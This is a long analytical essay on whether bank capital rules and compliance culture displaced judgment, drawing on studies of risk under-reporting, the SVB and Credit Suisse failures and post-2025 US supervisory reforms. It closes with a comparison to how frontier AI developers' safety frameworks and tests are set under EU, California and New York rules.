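| About 100 global banks with over $100bn of assets | Failure or government intervention | No clear link | Higher ratio, fewer failures |
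| About 8,500 insured US banks, mostly small | Failure | Higher ratio, fewer failures | No clear link |
| 91 listed banks with over $50bn of assets | Share returns in the crisis | No clear link | Higher ratio, better returns |
| 98 deposit-taking banks with over $50bn of assets | Share returns in the crisis | Higher ratio, better returns | No clear link |

"No clear link" means that chance could plausibly explain the result.

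The results for global banks and for insured US banks both come from *The dog and the frisbee*, a speech by two Bank of England officials, Haldane and Madouros (2012), who argued that simple rules often beat complicated ones when nobody knows the true probabilities. Of the global banks, 37 failed or needed government help. Their risk-weighted ratios in 2006 did not differ significantly from the survivors', but their leverage ratios were 1.2 percentage points lower on average. The estimates imply that a bank with a 37% chance of failing would have had about a 29% chance if its leverage ratio had been one percentage point higher.

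Among the insured US banks, 442 of which failed, the risk-weighted ratio was a better guide to failure than the leverage ratio. When Haldane and Madouros put both ratios into one calculation, a higher leverage ratio went with more failures. A sensible explanation is that, among banks with the same risk-weighted ratio, those with more capital relative to total assets also have riskier assets. If two banks both have a risk-weighted ratio of 10%, but one has capital worth 9% of its total assets and the other 6%, their average risk weights must be 90% and 60%. For small banks making ordinary loans, the weights seem to have contained real information about risk.

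Haldane and Madouros offered two reasons for the contrast. Risk weights may work better for simple banks than for complex ones. Or the minimum leverage ratio that American banks already had to meet may have encouraged them to buy riskier assets. If so, the leverage ratio's success among global banks is less impressive, because there was no international leverage requirement before the crisis, so many of those banks had little reason to manipulate the figure. The global result was also preliminary, and government intervention counted as failure, although intervention depends partly on how willing a government is to step in.

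They also tested the five kinds of indicator that supervisors commonly use to judge a bank: capital, asset quality, management, earnings and liquidity. They fitted a model with all five to random groups of 100 American banks, then used it to predict failures among about 4,300 others. The model did worse than assuming every bank had the same chance of failing. When fitted to groups of 1,000, it did better than that assumption, but a model using only the share of liquid assets did better still.

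*Bank Capital*, by Demirgüç-Kunt, Detragiache and Merrouche, looked at share prices instead of failures. It followed 381 listed banks in 12 countries from 2006 to early 2009, including the 91 large ones in the table. The main Basel ratio had no significant effect on returns, but a leverage ratio using only tier 1 capital had a significant effect among large banks during the crisis. Common equity also mattered across the full sample, even when measured against risk-weighted assets. Part of the problem was therefore what the rules accepted as capital, which fits the RBS case. The study's main weakness is its reliance on share prices, because a bank can survive and repay its depositors after its shareholders have lost nearly everything.

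Andrea Beltratti and René Stulz also used share returns but found almost the reverse in a 2009 draft, *Why Did Some Banks Perform Better During the Credit Crisis?* Among their 98 large banks, a higher risk-weighted tier 1 ratio went with better returns, and two unweighted ratios did not. When they added banks with as little as $10bn of assets, the unweighted ratios predicted returns better. Gary Gorton, an economist at Yale who discussed the draft, pointed out that their minimum for deposits excluded Northern Rock. Northern Rock was the best-known failure of wholesale funding, so the sample probably understates how much such funding mattered.

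Even so, funding mattered in the published study. According to the summary in *Banks and the Global Credit Crisis* (Beltratti and Stulz, 2012), large banks with more deposits and less fragile funding did better, as did those with more tier 1 capital. In slides from the same year, Stulz (2012) reported that the better performers' ratio of tangible equity to assets was about 50% higher than the others'.

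Most of these studies found that more capital helped, but they differ on which ratio best showed it. In 2006, a director of a small American bank could reasonably have seen a high risk-weighted ratio as a good sign. A director of a large international bank had much less reason to do so, and neither could have learned from the ratio whether the bank's lenders would keep funding it.

### Did banks bend their risk estimates?

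A capital ratio can be uninformative because of honest mistakes or because banks choose figures that suit them. To tell these causes apart, economists looked for cases where two banks estimated the same risk but only one could cut its capital requirement by estimating low.

Germany provided many such cases when it adopted Basel II in 2007. Supervisors had to approve each internal model, so large banks moved their loans to the new system in stages. A manufacturer might borrow from two of these banks. At one, the estimated chance that the manufacturer would default within a year already determined the capital requirement for its loan. The other bank, still waiting for approval, estimated the same probability, but its capital requirement did not depend on the result.

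Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, compared estimates of this kind using the German central bank's register of large loans. Of the 1,603 banks in their data, only 45 adopted internal models, but those 45 made about half of the loans. For the same firm in the same year, estimates of default risk were 22% to 29% lower where they affected capital requirements. The lower estimates reduced those requirements by 12.5% to 17.5%.

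The gap was widest for the loans that looked safest. Among loans with a reported default probability of up to 0.1%, the average estimate was 0.06%, but 0.53% defaulted. Small changes in default probability also have the largest effect on capital at this end of the scale. For every €100 of unsecured lending in this group, the required capital was €1.90 based on the reported figures, but would have been €6.10 based on the actual default rate. Behn and colleagues roughly estimated that using actual defaults across all the modelled loans would have raised the capital requirement on unsecured lending by €34.7bn, or 76%.

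Banks short of capital reported lower estimates of default risk than other banks for the same borrower. They apparently did not lower their estimates for existing loans when a portfolio moved to the new system, and a supervisor might have noticed if they had. Most of the understatement was in new loans. By 2009, estimates for loans made in the year after the reform fell short of actual defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more than estimates for loans made in the year before. This may be because banks stopped feeding unfavourable "soft" information, such as a loan officer's doubts about a firm's managers, into their models. That would require no fraud, and Behn and colleagues said their paper was not about fraud.

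The banks also charged higher interest on the loans with the lower capital requirements. This suggests that the people setting prices knew the loans were risky even though the regulatory estimates showed them as safe. Interest rates reflect more than the chance of default, and Behn and colleagues had to infer them from repayment data for a fraction of the loans. But if this interpretation is right, Basel II's use test failed. The test was meant to make banks rely on these estimates in their lending, yet their loan pricing still reflected risks that the estimates left out.

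These results come from 2008 to 2012, so they can't explain the leverage banks built up before the crisis. They are better evidence of how banks respond once their own estimates determine a requirement.

Data on trading books cover a longer period. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected 497 quarterly observations from large American, European and Canadian banks between 2002 and 2013. They counted "breaches", days when a bank lost more than its reported value at risk. At the 99% standard, a correct model should produce breaches on 1% of trading days, or an average of 0.63 in a 63-day quarter, however risky the bank's trading is.

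| Period | Average breaches per bank per quarter |
|---|---|
| Expected from a correct model | 0.63 |
| 2002 to 2006 | 0.09 |
| 2007 to 2009 | 1.52 |
| 2010 to 2013 | 0.15 |

Before the crisis, a typical bank had about one breach every three years, far fewer than the expected two or three a year. If anything, the models seemed to overstate risk. A supervisor who relied on this check would have had little reason to worry, like the FSA with RBS's model before August 2007.

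When a bank's equity was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, it had 1.17 more breaches during that quarter. Begley and colleagues compared each bank with itself over time and controlled for market-wide shocks, so neither a permanently poor model nor a generally bad quarter explains the result. The pattern could still be innocent, because a bank that had misunderstood mortgage securities might have lost capital and then kept being surprised by further losses.

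To test this, they compared banks on either side of a threshold in the Basel rules. Supervisors put a bank with up to four breaches in the past year in a green zone, and one with five to nine in a yellow zone, where it faces more scrutiny and a higher capital multiplier. A bank already in the yellow zone has less to lose from another breach. Banks just over the threshold had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just under it. Any slight difference in model quality between banks with four breaches and banks with five would hardly explain such a large gap.

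Syndicated loans, in which several banks lend to one borrower together, offer another way to compare estimates of the same risk. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, found that banks with less capital reported lower risk to regulators than other members of the same syndicate. The estimates from banks with less capital also explained less of the variation in loan prices, which suggests that they contained less information. In an earlier version, *Banks' incentives and the quality of internal risk models*, the gap in default estimates reached one percentage point across a bank's portfolio. The relationship held when Plosser and Santos allowed for lasting differences between banks, such as an optimism that could lead a bank both to hold little capital and to expect few defaults.

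Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, compared the risk estimates that nine large American banks made for shared loans. The estimates differed a lot, but only a few banks were systematically high or low. This suggests that banks can disagree widely about a borrower without trying to reduce their capital requirements. Even if banks understate risk on average, not every bank necessarily does.

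Banks had other ways to improve a ratio. Santos (2018) and his co-authors found that banks with less capital picked syndicated loans that were more exposed to general downturns and earned more interest than other loans with the same rating. This required no misreporting. Gropp, Mosk and colleagues (2020), in *Supranational Rules, National Discretion*, studied a 2011 exercise in which the European banking regulator made some banks raise their capital ratios. The banks used discretion in the calculation to inflate their regulatory capital, without a matching increase in shareholders' equity or reduction in risk. Sizova found that after American regulators changed their rules to capture trading risk better, banks reported lower risk and understated it more often.

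This is good evidence that many banks tried to meet the rules with as little capital as possible. It is also some evidence against the claim that they mistook compliance for safety, because a bank that charges for a risk it does not report has noticed the risk. However, its directors may have seen only the reported estimate.

### Boards, supervisors and attention

If replacing judgment with rule-following did much damage, banks whose boards exercised independent judgment should have done better than others under the same rules. Researchers can't observe judgment in hundreds of boardrooms, so they use proxies from public documents.

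According to Todesco's *Good Governance Was Not a Blessing During the Credit Crisis*, the published study by Beltratti and Stulz covered 164 banks in 32 countries. It scored boards on measures such as directors' independence, committee make-up and transparency. Banks with higher scores, conventionally considered better governed, did worse in the crisis and had not been less risky beforehand. Beltratti and Stulz thought these boards might have favoured the risks that shareholders were rewarding at the time. The quarter of banks that performed worst in the crisis had returned 38.7% in 2006, compared with 26% for the quarter that performed best.

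This weakens the case for preventing bank failures mainly by reorganising boards, but it is less informative about substitution. Such an index can measure how many directors are independent and whether a committee exists, but not whether anyone on the committee disagreed with the chief executive. Two banks with every recommended structure would get the same score, even if one had adopted them for appearance's sake and the other's directors argued about its funding every month.

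The evidence on supervisors has the same weakness. In the 2009 draft, banks did better in countries with stricter oversight of capital and more independent supervisors. The larger published study found no systematic benefit from stronger regulation, except that banks did better where the law restricted their activities. Those banks had looked no less risky than others before the crisis, so the restrictions may have helped by keeping them out of businesses that later lost money. Turner's comparison of supervision in four countries also found no simple pattern.

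Beltratti and Stulz acknowledged that they had measured supervisors' formal powers. A supervisor with the legal right to question a bank's business model might never use it, and an active one might get results with fewer powers. They called for measures of how supervisors behave.

Attention is harder still to measure. Haldane and Madouros wrote that monitoring many small, rule-based risks "may have caused supervisors to overlook potentially life-threatening ones". They reported that British banks' regulatory returns grew from about 150 entries in 1974 to more than 7,500 by 2012. Britain had one financial regulator for roughly every 11,000 people working in finance in 1980, and one for every 300 in 2011. But this growth doesn't show that anyone spent less time on serious risks, since the extra staff might have handled the extra forms. Their evidence that rules cause defensive behaviour came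 from medicine, where doctors who fear being sued may order unnecessary treatment.

### What the rival explanations add

Badly designed pay could explain why people took risks they understood, which substitution cannot. A loan officer whose bonus depends on the volume of lending has a reason to make a doubtful loan even if the bank's own pricing reflects the danger. But the statistical evidence is thin. In their 2009 draft, Beltratti and Stulz found no consistent link between returns in the crisis and an index of banks' pay policies, or between returns and insiders' ownership of shares. The FSA had likewise observed that many executives of failing firms had large shareholdings. These findings mainly weaken the idea that top executives gambled because they had nothing to lose. An index for a whole company would not detect the effect of bonuses on a mortgage desk.

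Expected bailouts help explain why creditors lent to large banks cheaply without demanding more capital, whatever the directors believed. Cheap borrowing made high leverage attractive. Demirgüç-Kunt listed expected bailouts among the things that encouraged excessive risk-taking. Beltratti and Stulz found that banks in countries with formal deposit insurance had taken more risks of their own before the crisis, though they did no worse during it. But rescues protected creditors much better than shareholders. Shareholders in the worst-performing quarter of banks lost 85% on average, so an executive with most of his wealth in the bank's shares would still have had a strong reason to avoid failure.

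Another possibility is that nearly everyone made the same mistake about the economy. The FSA traced it partly to very high saving in China and other countries, much of which went into government bonds. Investors could earn over 3% a year above inflation on British government bonds in 1990, with almost no risk, but less than 2% in the years before the crisis. So they looked for slightly better returns on assets that seemed nearly as safe. Credit became easier to get, and rising house prices made careless lending look harmless for a time. This explains why banks in many countries got into trouble together, and why investors who had no capital requirement to meet were equally confident.

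Share prices support this explanation, because investors had favoured the banks that later lost most. Stulz reported that the banks that did better had not looked safer in 2006 on several conventional measures of risk, although they had more tangible equity. But a common mistake can't by itself explain why one bank's shares lost 99.5% and another's gained 29%. The banks' own choices about capital and funding help explain the difference.

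The capital rules may also have been too weak. Haldane and Madouros calculated that the largest banks would have needed a leverage ratio above 7% to guard against failure in this crisis. A ratio of about 4% would have best balanced missed failures against false alarms about banks that survived. The new Basel III rules set the minimum at 3%. The FSA wanted the capital requirement for trading assets to increase several times over. Beck noted in *Bank Capital* that some observers wanted banks to have several times as much capital as before, while others worried about the effect on investment.

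A bank can fail under a weak rule even if its directors don't confuse compliance with safety. They might study their mortgages carefully, reach the same optimistic view as the regulators, and run the bank with too little capital. Conversely, if the minimum had been 7% of total assets, a bank whose board never looked beyond it would have been much more likely to absorb its losses. Substituting compliance for judgment is most dangerous when the requirement is a poor measure of the risk, so showing that the rules were weak doesn't rule out that boards did this. But the weakness of the rules makes it harder to tell how much of the damage the boards' complacency caused.

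### The missing comparison

No one has observed the same banks without the capital rules, so we can't know whether their directors would have examined risks more carefully, or relied on the same models and run the banks with even less capital. Banks had developed value at risk for their own use, so many of the mistakes would probably have happened anyway.

The German study comes closest to the missing comparison, but it covers only one number. It compares a firm's estimated default probability where the estimate affects capital and where it does not. A similar test of substitution would need records from many boards before and after supervisors approved their banks' models. The case for substitution would be much stronger if directors asked fewer questions about a portfolio after approval, while directors at banks still waiting for approval kept asking. The closest evidence on record is one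 bank's response, that of Northern Rock to its approval in June 2007.

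## 2010 to 2026: Reforms meant to restore judgment, and the bank failures of 2023

After the crisis, regulators changed capital rules, bank supervision and the penalties for senior bankers. Most of the changes addressed a specific way that meeting the old requirements had misled people about risk. In March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) in California and Credit Suisse in Switzerland collapsed within ten days of each other, and their failures give some idea of how well the changes had worked.

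### New requirements and new targets

Basel III added a leverage limit, which requires a bank's tier 1 capital to be at least 3% of its total assets plus some of its commitments. The invented bank with £100bn of mortgages and a modelled weight of 15% needed only £1.2bn of capital under Basel II, but would need £3bn under this limit. Banks soon learned to manage the new ratio too, by shrinking their balance sheets just before reporting dates. The Basel Committee warned them against this in 2018.

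The Committee also restricted internal models. Under an agreement of December 2017, a bank's models cannot reduce its total risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what the standard weights would give. For trading, the Committee replaced value at risk with expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 2.5% of outcomes. The insurance contract that paid out £100m with a probability of 0.7% had a value at risk of zero, but its expected shortfall is £28m (0.7 divided by 2.5, times £100m). A trader can therefore no longer hide a large loss by making it less likely than the cut-off. Countries have been slow to adopt these changes, and Britain postponed the floor on models until 2027, so there is little evidence yet on whether the changes make capital ratios more informative.

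The liquidity coverage ratio filled the largest gap in the old rules. It requires banks to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of a standard crisis, whereas the rule that applied to Northern Rock had covered about a week. The calculation assumes how much of each kind of funding would leave in that time. For ordinary companies' uninsured deposits, it assumes at most 40%.

Stress tests were supposed to correct the reliance on recent history. A supervisor invents a severe recession and estimates how much capital each bank would have left at the end. The common objection is that banks will prepare for the supervisor's recession and neglect other dangers. Large American banks have a reason to do this, because the results have determined part of their capital requirements since 2020. The supervisor may also choose the wrong recession. In early 2022, shortly before American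 interest rates rose faster than they had in four decades, the Federal Reserve's severe scenario kept short-term rates near zero.

### Judgment and personal responsibility

In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) took over supervising banks' safety from the FSA in 2013. It promised to judge whether each bank's business was sound and what might threaten it in future, and to focus less on checking processes. No large British bank has needed a government rescue since then. However, banks also have more capital and liquid assets than in 2007, so this is weak evidence that the PRA's judgments have been good.

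Since 2016, British banks have also had to give each senior manager a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can punish the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. This makes it harder to argue that nobody was to blame for a decision because everyone took part in it.

In 2023 the PRA fined the former chief information officer of TSB, a bank whose move to a new computer system in 2018 had locked customers out of their accounts. He had not made sure that TSB got enough assurance that its supplier was ready. RBS's directors made a similar mistake when they took comfort from other people's checks on ABN AMRO. The threat of a fine gives managers a reason to check for themselves, but also a reason to document the reasonable steps they took, which is the habit Michael Power had criticised. Fines like this are rare, and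 it is hard to know which effect is stronger.

### Silicon Valley Bank changed its assumptions

SVB served technology start-ups and the funds that invested in them. Its parent group tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as these customers deposited the money they had raised. The group put much of that money into long-term mortgage bonds backed by the American government or its agencies. At the end of 2022 its common equity was 12% of risk-weighted assets, against an average of 10% at similar banks, according to *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, a chapter of the April 2023 review by the Federal Reserve, SVB's main federal supervisor. But 94% of its deposits were uninsured, compared with 41% at the other banks.

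The bonds were very unlikely to default, but their value fell when interest rates rose. SVB had about $91bn of bonds that it meant to hold to maturity, with an average duration of 6.2 years, so a rise of one percentage point in interest rates would cut their value by about 6.2%, or $5.6bn. Rates rose much more than that, and by the end of 2022 these bonds were worth $15.1bn less than their value in the accounts, as Bloomberg Law reported. The loss was nearly as large as SVB's shareholders' equity of about $16bn. Accounting rules let a bank ignore such losses if it intends to keep the bonds, so the loss did not reduce SVB's capital ratio.

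SVB had its own measure of this danger, the economic value of equity. To calculate it, a bank estimates what its assets and debts are worth today, then estimates them again as if interest rates had changed. Higher rates reduce the value of its bonds, but they also make its deposits more valuable to the bank, because it keeps paying low interest on them while borrowing elsewhere becomes more expensive. The benefit depends on how long depositors will leave their money in the bank at low interest, which nobody knows in advance.

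A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the assumption. A bank has $100 of assets, $90 of deposits and a 20% limit on the loss of equity. Interest rates then rise by one percentage point.

| | Deposits assumed to last 1 year | Deposits assumed to last 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the value of assets (duration 4 years) | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| Fall in the value of deposits owed | $0.90 | $2.70 |
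| Loss of equity | $3.10 | $1.30 |
| Loss as a share of the $10 of equity | 31% | 13% |
| Result | Over the limit | Within the limit |

SVB had been over its limit on and off since 2017. In April 2022 it lengthened the assumed duration of its deposits, relying on a consultant's study and its own analysis. The measured risk fell, but "no risk had been taken off the balance sheet", according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* (SVBFG was the parent group). The new assumption was particularly doubtful because most of the deposits were recent and depositors tend to move their money sooner when rates rise quickly. SVB was also selling its hedges against higher rates, because its managers were more worried about losing income if rates fell. It was soon over the limit again.

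Something similar happened with liquidity. In July 2022 SVB became subject to a federal rule that required enough liquid assets to cover 30 days of its own stress test, and it failed the test repeatedly. By the end of August it was about $18bn short. Its managers arranged some extra borrowing, and in October they changed two of the test's assumptions. One change lowered the liquidity SVB needed by about $8bn and the other by about $5bn. The Federal Reserve could not establish why they made these changes. Whatever the reason, SVB had designed the test itself, and the test was no better protected against convenient assumptions than banks' internal models were in 2007.

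The board's risk committee, a body of the kind Walker had recommended, heard that the interest-rate measure was over its limit. The Federal Reserve found no evidence that the full board heard this. The board's statement of how much risk it would accept left the measure out and covered only what would happen to income if interest rates fell. SVB dropped the measure from its last annual report after publishing it voluntarily for a decade.

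The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of the review found that SVB's directors often treated supervisors' criticisms as "a compliance exercise rather than a critical risk-management issue". This is more direct than any finding about a bank's board in Walker's report. SVB hired consultants to prepare for the stricter rules that apply to larger banks, and its internal papers focused more on those rules and on answering supervisors than on the dangers the bank faced.

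This is good evidence that compliance took attention away from risk, but SVB can't have taken meeting the requirements as proof of safety, because it was not meeting them. It had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Pay was also part of the problem, because senior managers were rewarded for short-term earnings and shareholder returns, with no adjustment for risk.

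### Supervisors who waited for more evidence

The supervisors made a mistake closer to the one made before 2008. Until 2021 they had relied on standard measures for smaller banks, such as the share of assets funded by "core" deposits. SVB's funding looked stable on that measure because "core" deposits included its large uninsured accounts. Supervisors also rated the bank's management satisfactory from 2017 to 2021 despite repeatedly criticising how it handled risk, partly because profits were strong and the weaknesses had not yet caused losses.

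In 2021 SVB moved into the group of larger banks, and a new team of about 20 supervisors replaced one of about eight. Within months the new team found basic weaknesses in how the bank managed liquidity. But their colleagues had recently rated the bank satisfactory, and the new supervisors doubted whether they could reasonably change the rating so soon. The Federal Reserve concluded that the old rating had become the new team's default view of SVB.

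Supervisors finally downgraded SVB's management in August 2022. They spent more than seven months preparing an informal enforcement action, a written agreement requiring SVB to fix its problems, but SVB failed before they delivered it. They had put off a full examination of its interest-rate risk until the third quarter of 2023. According to the Federal Reserve, staff in Washington who assess the regional Reserve Banks rated the San Francisco Fed's supervision of large banks "Strong" in 2022.

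On 8 March 2023 SVB announced that it had lost $1.8bn selling bonds and wanted to raise new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40bn the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw over $100bn more the day after. Together these withdrawals came to about 85% of its deposits. Customers of Washington Mutual, the largest American bank to fail in 2008, had withdrawn $19bn in 16 days.

The liquidity coverage ratio did not yet apply to SVB, because the Federal Reserve had relaxed its rules in 2019 and gave growing banks a long time to adjust. Under the earlier rules, SVB would have been about 9% short of the required liquid assets in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023. A breach might have forced its managers to act. But even if SVB had complied, it could not have survived the run without help, because the ratio is based on a much slower loss of deposits.

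### Credit Suisse met the requirements

On 15 March 2023 the Swiss supervisor, FINMA (2023), and the Swiss National Bank announced that Credit Suisse met the capital and liquidity requirements for banks important to the whole financial system. That night Credit Suisse asked the central bank for emergency cash to stay solvent. Four days later UBS agreed to take it over with state support. As with Northern Rock in 2007, officials had responded to a loss of confidence with a statement about requirements.

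These requirements were much tougher than the ones Northern Rock had met. At the end of 2022 Credit Suisse's common equity was 14.1% of risk-weighted assets, and its unweighted leverage ratio was 7.7%, according to FINMA's *Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis* (2023). That was roughly the leverage ratio that Haldane and Madouros thought the largest banks would have needed in 2008, though the definitions differ somewhat. Credit Suisse still failed. Clients left after years of losses and scandals, and between 2011 and 2022 the bank had to raise new capital from investors six times, for a total of over 20bn francs.

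The figures for the whole group also looked better than those for the parent bank, Credit Suisse AG, which owned the foreign subsidiaries. Suppose a parent pays 10bn francs each for two subsidiaries that are now worth 6bn and 14bn. If it values them together, they are still worth the 20bn it paid. If it values them separately, it must write the first down by 4bn and cannot write the second up above its cost. Switzerland was moving to separate valuation, and in 2017 FINMA granted Credit Suisse AG a "regulatory filter", which let it calculate its capital as if the change had not happened.

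FINMA had expected the filter to add about 8bn francs to the parent bank's capital, but it added 15.3bn when first applied in 2019. The Parliamentary Investigation Committee's *Conduct of federal authorities in the context of the Credit Suisse crisis* (2024) explains that without the filter, the capital ratio would have fallen to 5% by the third quarter of 2022, well below the minimum. The committee thought the filter was lawful but inappropriate, and said it preserved "the appearance of sufficient capitalisation until the very end". FINMA had eased the requirement itself by allowing the filter, and because the parent bank then complied, FINMA had less reason to intervene and did not have to order Credit Suisse to raise more capital earlier.

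Between 2018 and 2022, FINMA carried out 108 on-site reviews at Credit Suisse and identified 382 points that needed action, 113 of them high-risk or critical. The bank always responded formally, but mostly by changing the design of particular processes and controls, and similar weaknesses then turned up in other departments. Its outside auditor reported about 100 findings and recommendations a year, yet kept confirming until just before the takeover that the bank met the conditions of its licence.

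This is box-ticking in the ordinary sense, since the bank dealt with each finding but not the cause. Its directors may not have thought the bank was safe, though. It had paid about 15bn francs in fines and settlements since 2010, which probably gave them more warnings than most boards get. In 2021 two clients, the finance company Greensill and the investment fund Archegos, collapsed and badly damaged the bank. Its internal auditors then looked for risks that the controls had missed, and found a few that the people doing the business already knew about but the risk staff had never recorded.

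Official approval was also a poor guide to whether the bank's emergency plans would work. FINMA had approved its recovery plan in 2022, but some of its measures could not be carried out as planned when the crisis came.

FINMA said it had reached the limits of its legal powers, and asked for the ability to fine banks and for rules on senior managers like Britain's. The Parliamentary Investigation Committee (2024) described FINMA's supervision as intensive but not effective enough. It found that FINMA had very rarely turned its demands into formal rulings, and regretted that FINMA had not used one of its strongest powers, withdrawing its recognition that the bank was properly run. New powers might have helped, but FINMA had hesitated to use the ones it already had and might have hesitated to use the new ones too.

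### The American dispute over process

In the United States, SVB's failure strengthened the argument that bank examiners waste time on paperwork and miss the risks that cause banks to fail. It also strengthened the opposing argument that bad paperwork is often the first visible sign of those risks.

The first argument has prevailed since 2025. In November of that year the Federal Reserve (2025) released new operating principles that told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and avoid "excessive attention to processes, procedures, and documentation" (memo quoted in Fortune, 2025). Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said the aim was to sharpen supervision, not narrow it. For lesser shortcomings, the principles brought back observations that a bank does not have to act on (Simpson Thacher, 2025). The Federal Reserve strengthened some of the principles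 in May 2026, and on balance the new version favours banks, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Federal Reserve Board Clarifies and Amplifies Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026).

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, went further and made a binding rule. They proposed it in October 2025 and completed it on 27 August 2026, and it took effect on 2 November. The rule defines an "unsafe or unsound practice", the legal basis for many orders against banks. According to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026), the practice must depart from generally accepted standards of prudence, and it must either have already caused material financial harm or be likely, if it continues, to cause such harm or put the deposit insurance fund at material risk.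 The rule also sets common standards for "matters requiring attention", the formal criticisms that examiners send to banks. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026).

Supporters present these changes as a cure for box-ticking. The law firm Jones Day's *Federal Reserve Overhauls Its Approach to Supervision* (2025) told banks to expect fewer "check-the-box" requirements. The economist Paul Kupiec (2023) had told the Senate two months after SVB failed that virtually all the supervisors' recommendations to the bank concerned processes, and that none addressed the actual risks in its funding, interest-rate exposure or capital.

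The list of SVB's 31 open findings largely supports him. Fifteen concerned computer systems, data, information security or outside suppliers. Only one was specifically about interest-rate risk, and supervisors issued it less than four months before the bank failed. They also criticised SVB's liquidity stress tests, but still described its liquidity as sufficient.

But Kupiec overstated his case. In November 2021, sixteen months before the run, supervisors told SVB that its stress test relied on unsuitable assumptions about deposits and that its recent inflows were concentrated in uninsured accounts. These criticisms of process identified the weakness that destroyed the bank. SVB was then growing quickly and making good profits, so an examiner who had to show that its stress testing was likely to cause material financial harm might well have struggled.

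Critics of the changes include Michael Barr, Bowman's predecessor, who led the review of SVB. That review gives them two more reasons for concern. Examiners noticed problems with SVB's management of interest-rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but until November 2022 they raised these only as advisories or spoken observations, and SVB did not fix them. The new principles encourage examiners to use this milder kind of criticism for shortcomings that don't yet look material. Staff also told the reviewers that, from about 2018, they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and gather more proof before criticising them. The review found that this pressure contributed to delays, though the reviewers could not determine how much.

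The Credit Suisse case doesn't fully support either side. FINMA's findings about weak controls were accurate early warnings, which supports the critics. But the bank responded to hundreds of these findings mostly by redesigning processes, and supporters could reasonably say that a few demands about capital or the investment bank would have done more good.

Much depends on how examiners interpret "material". If it includes losses that a bank could plausibly suffer, the new approach might have led examiners to SVB's bonds early in 2022, had it been in force then. If examiners wait for the danger to appear in a bank's results, they will repeat the mistake of the supervisors who excused SVB's weak controls because its profits were good. The OCC and FDIC rule has been in force for only a month, and no bank failure has tested it yet.

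## 2023 to 2026: Who sets the safety tests for frontier AI, and what passing them shows

Rules for AI developers are much newer than bank rules, and none resembles the 8% capital ratio. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, write their own safety frameworks. Each framework lists the dangerous capabilities the company tests for, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and what the company will do if a model has them. Twenty companies made voluntary safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Lawmakers in Europe and several American states have since written much of this practice into law.

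Basel I's risk weight on mortgages became a worse guide to losses partly because banks responded to it. An AI safety test could likewise become a worse guide to a model's risks once a company has to pass it before selling the model. How likely this is depends on who writes the test and how much its result can show.

### The rules in late 2026

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. The details are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted with feedback from the industry. Signing the code is voluntary, and a company can show in another way that it obeys the Act.

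Under the code's safety chapter, a company defines its own tiers of risk, based mainly on what its models can do, and explains which it considers acceptable. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond what the model has reached. The company may release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable after allowing a safety margin. Before release, it sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. In the report, the company must justify its decision and describe the foreseeable conditions in which its reasoning would no longer hold, an exercise that would have helped many bank boards assess their funding.

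According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission was due to start enforcing these obligations on 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. It can demand information, inspect a model or order its recall.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires less. It covers companies with annual revenue above $500m that train models using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. These companies must write, publish and implement a framework, and send the state summaries of certain assessments of catastrophic risk, according to CalMatters' digest of the bill. An analysis for the California Assembly called this a "very light-touch approach" centred on transparency.

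New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks, will have broad powers to write detailed rules and enforce them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

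Early versions of both state laws would have made developers hire outside evaluators, but legislators removed that requirement. The final versions only require companies to disclose whether they used any, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the think tank CSIS. Illinois's SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, is the only American law that makes developers have their safety practices independently audited, as Dunne (2026) notes in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*.

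Congress has not passed a comparable law. In June 2026 the White House set up a voluntary scheme under which companies can let the government examine models before release. The same month, two House members published a bipartisan draft that would override state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It would also require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). In September, senators were working on a stronger draft that would also override state laws, but would impose a duty of care on developers and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

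### Banks had less freedom than AI developers

Basel II let approved banks estimate how risky their own loans were. The AI rules give developers a similar role, and in some ways a larger one.

| | Banks with internal models under Basel II | EU code | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the threshold? | The Basel Committee and national supervisors | The developer | The developer |
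| Who runs the test? | The bank | The developer, usually with outside evaluators | The developer |
| Who can reject the method? | The supervisor, before the bank uses it | The Commission, but the developer needs no prior approval | Nobody has to approve it, though New York's regulator can write rules |
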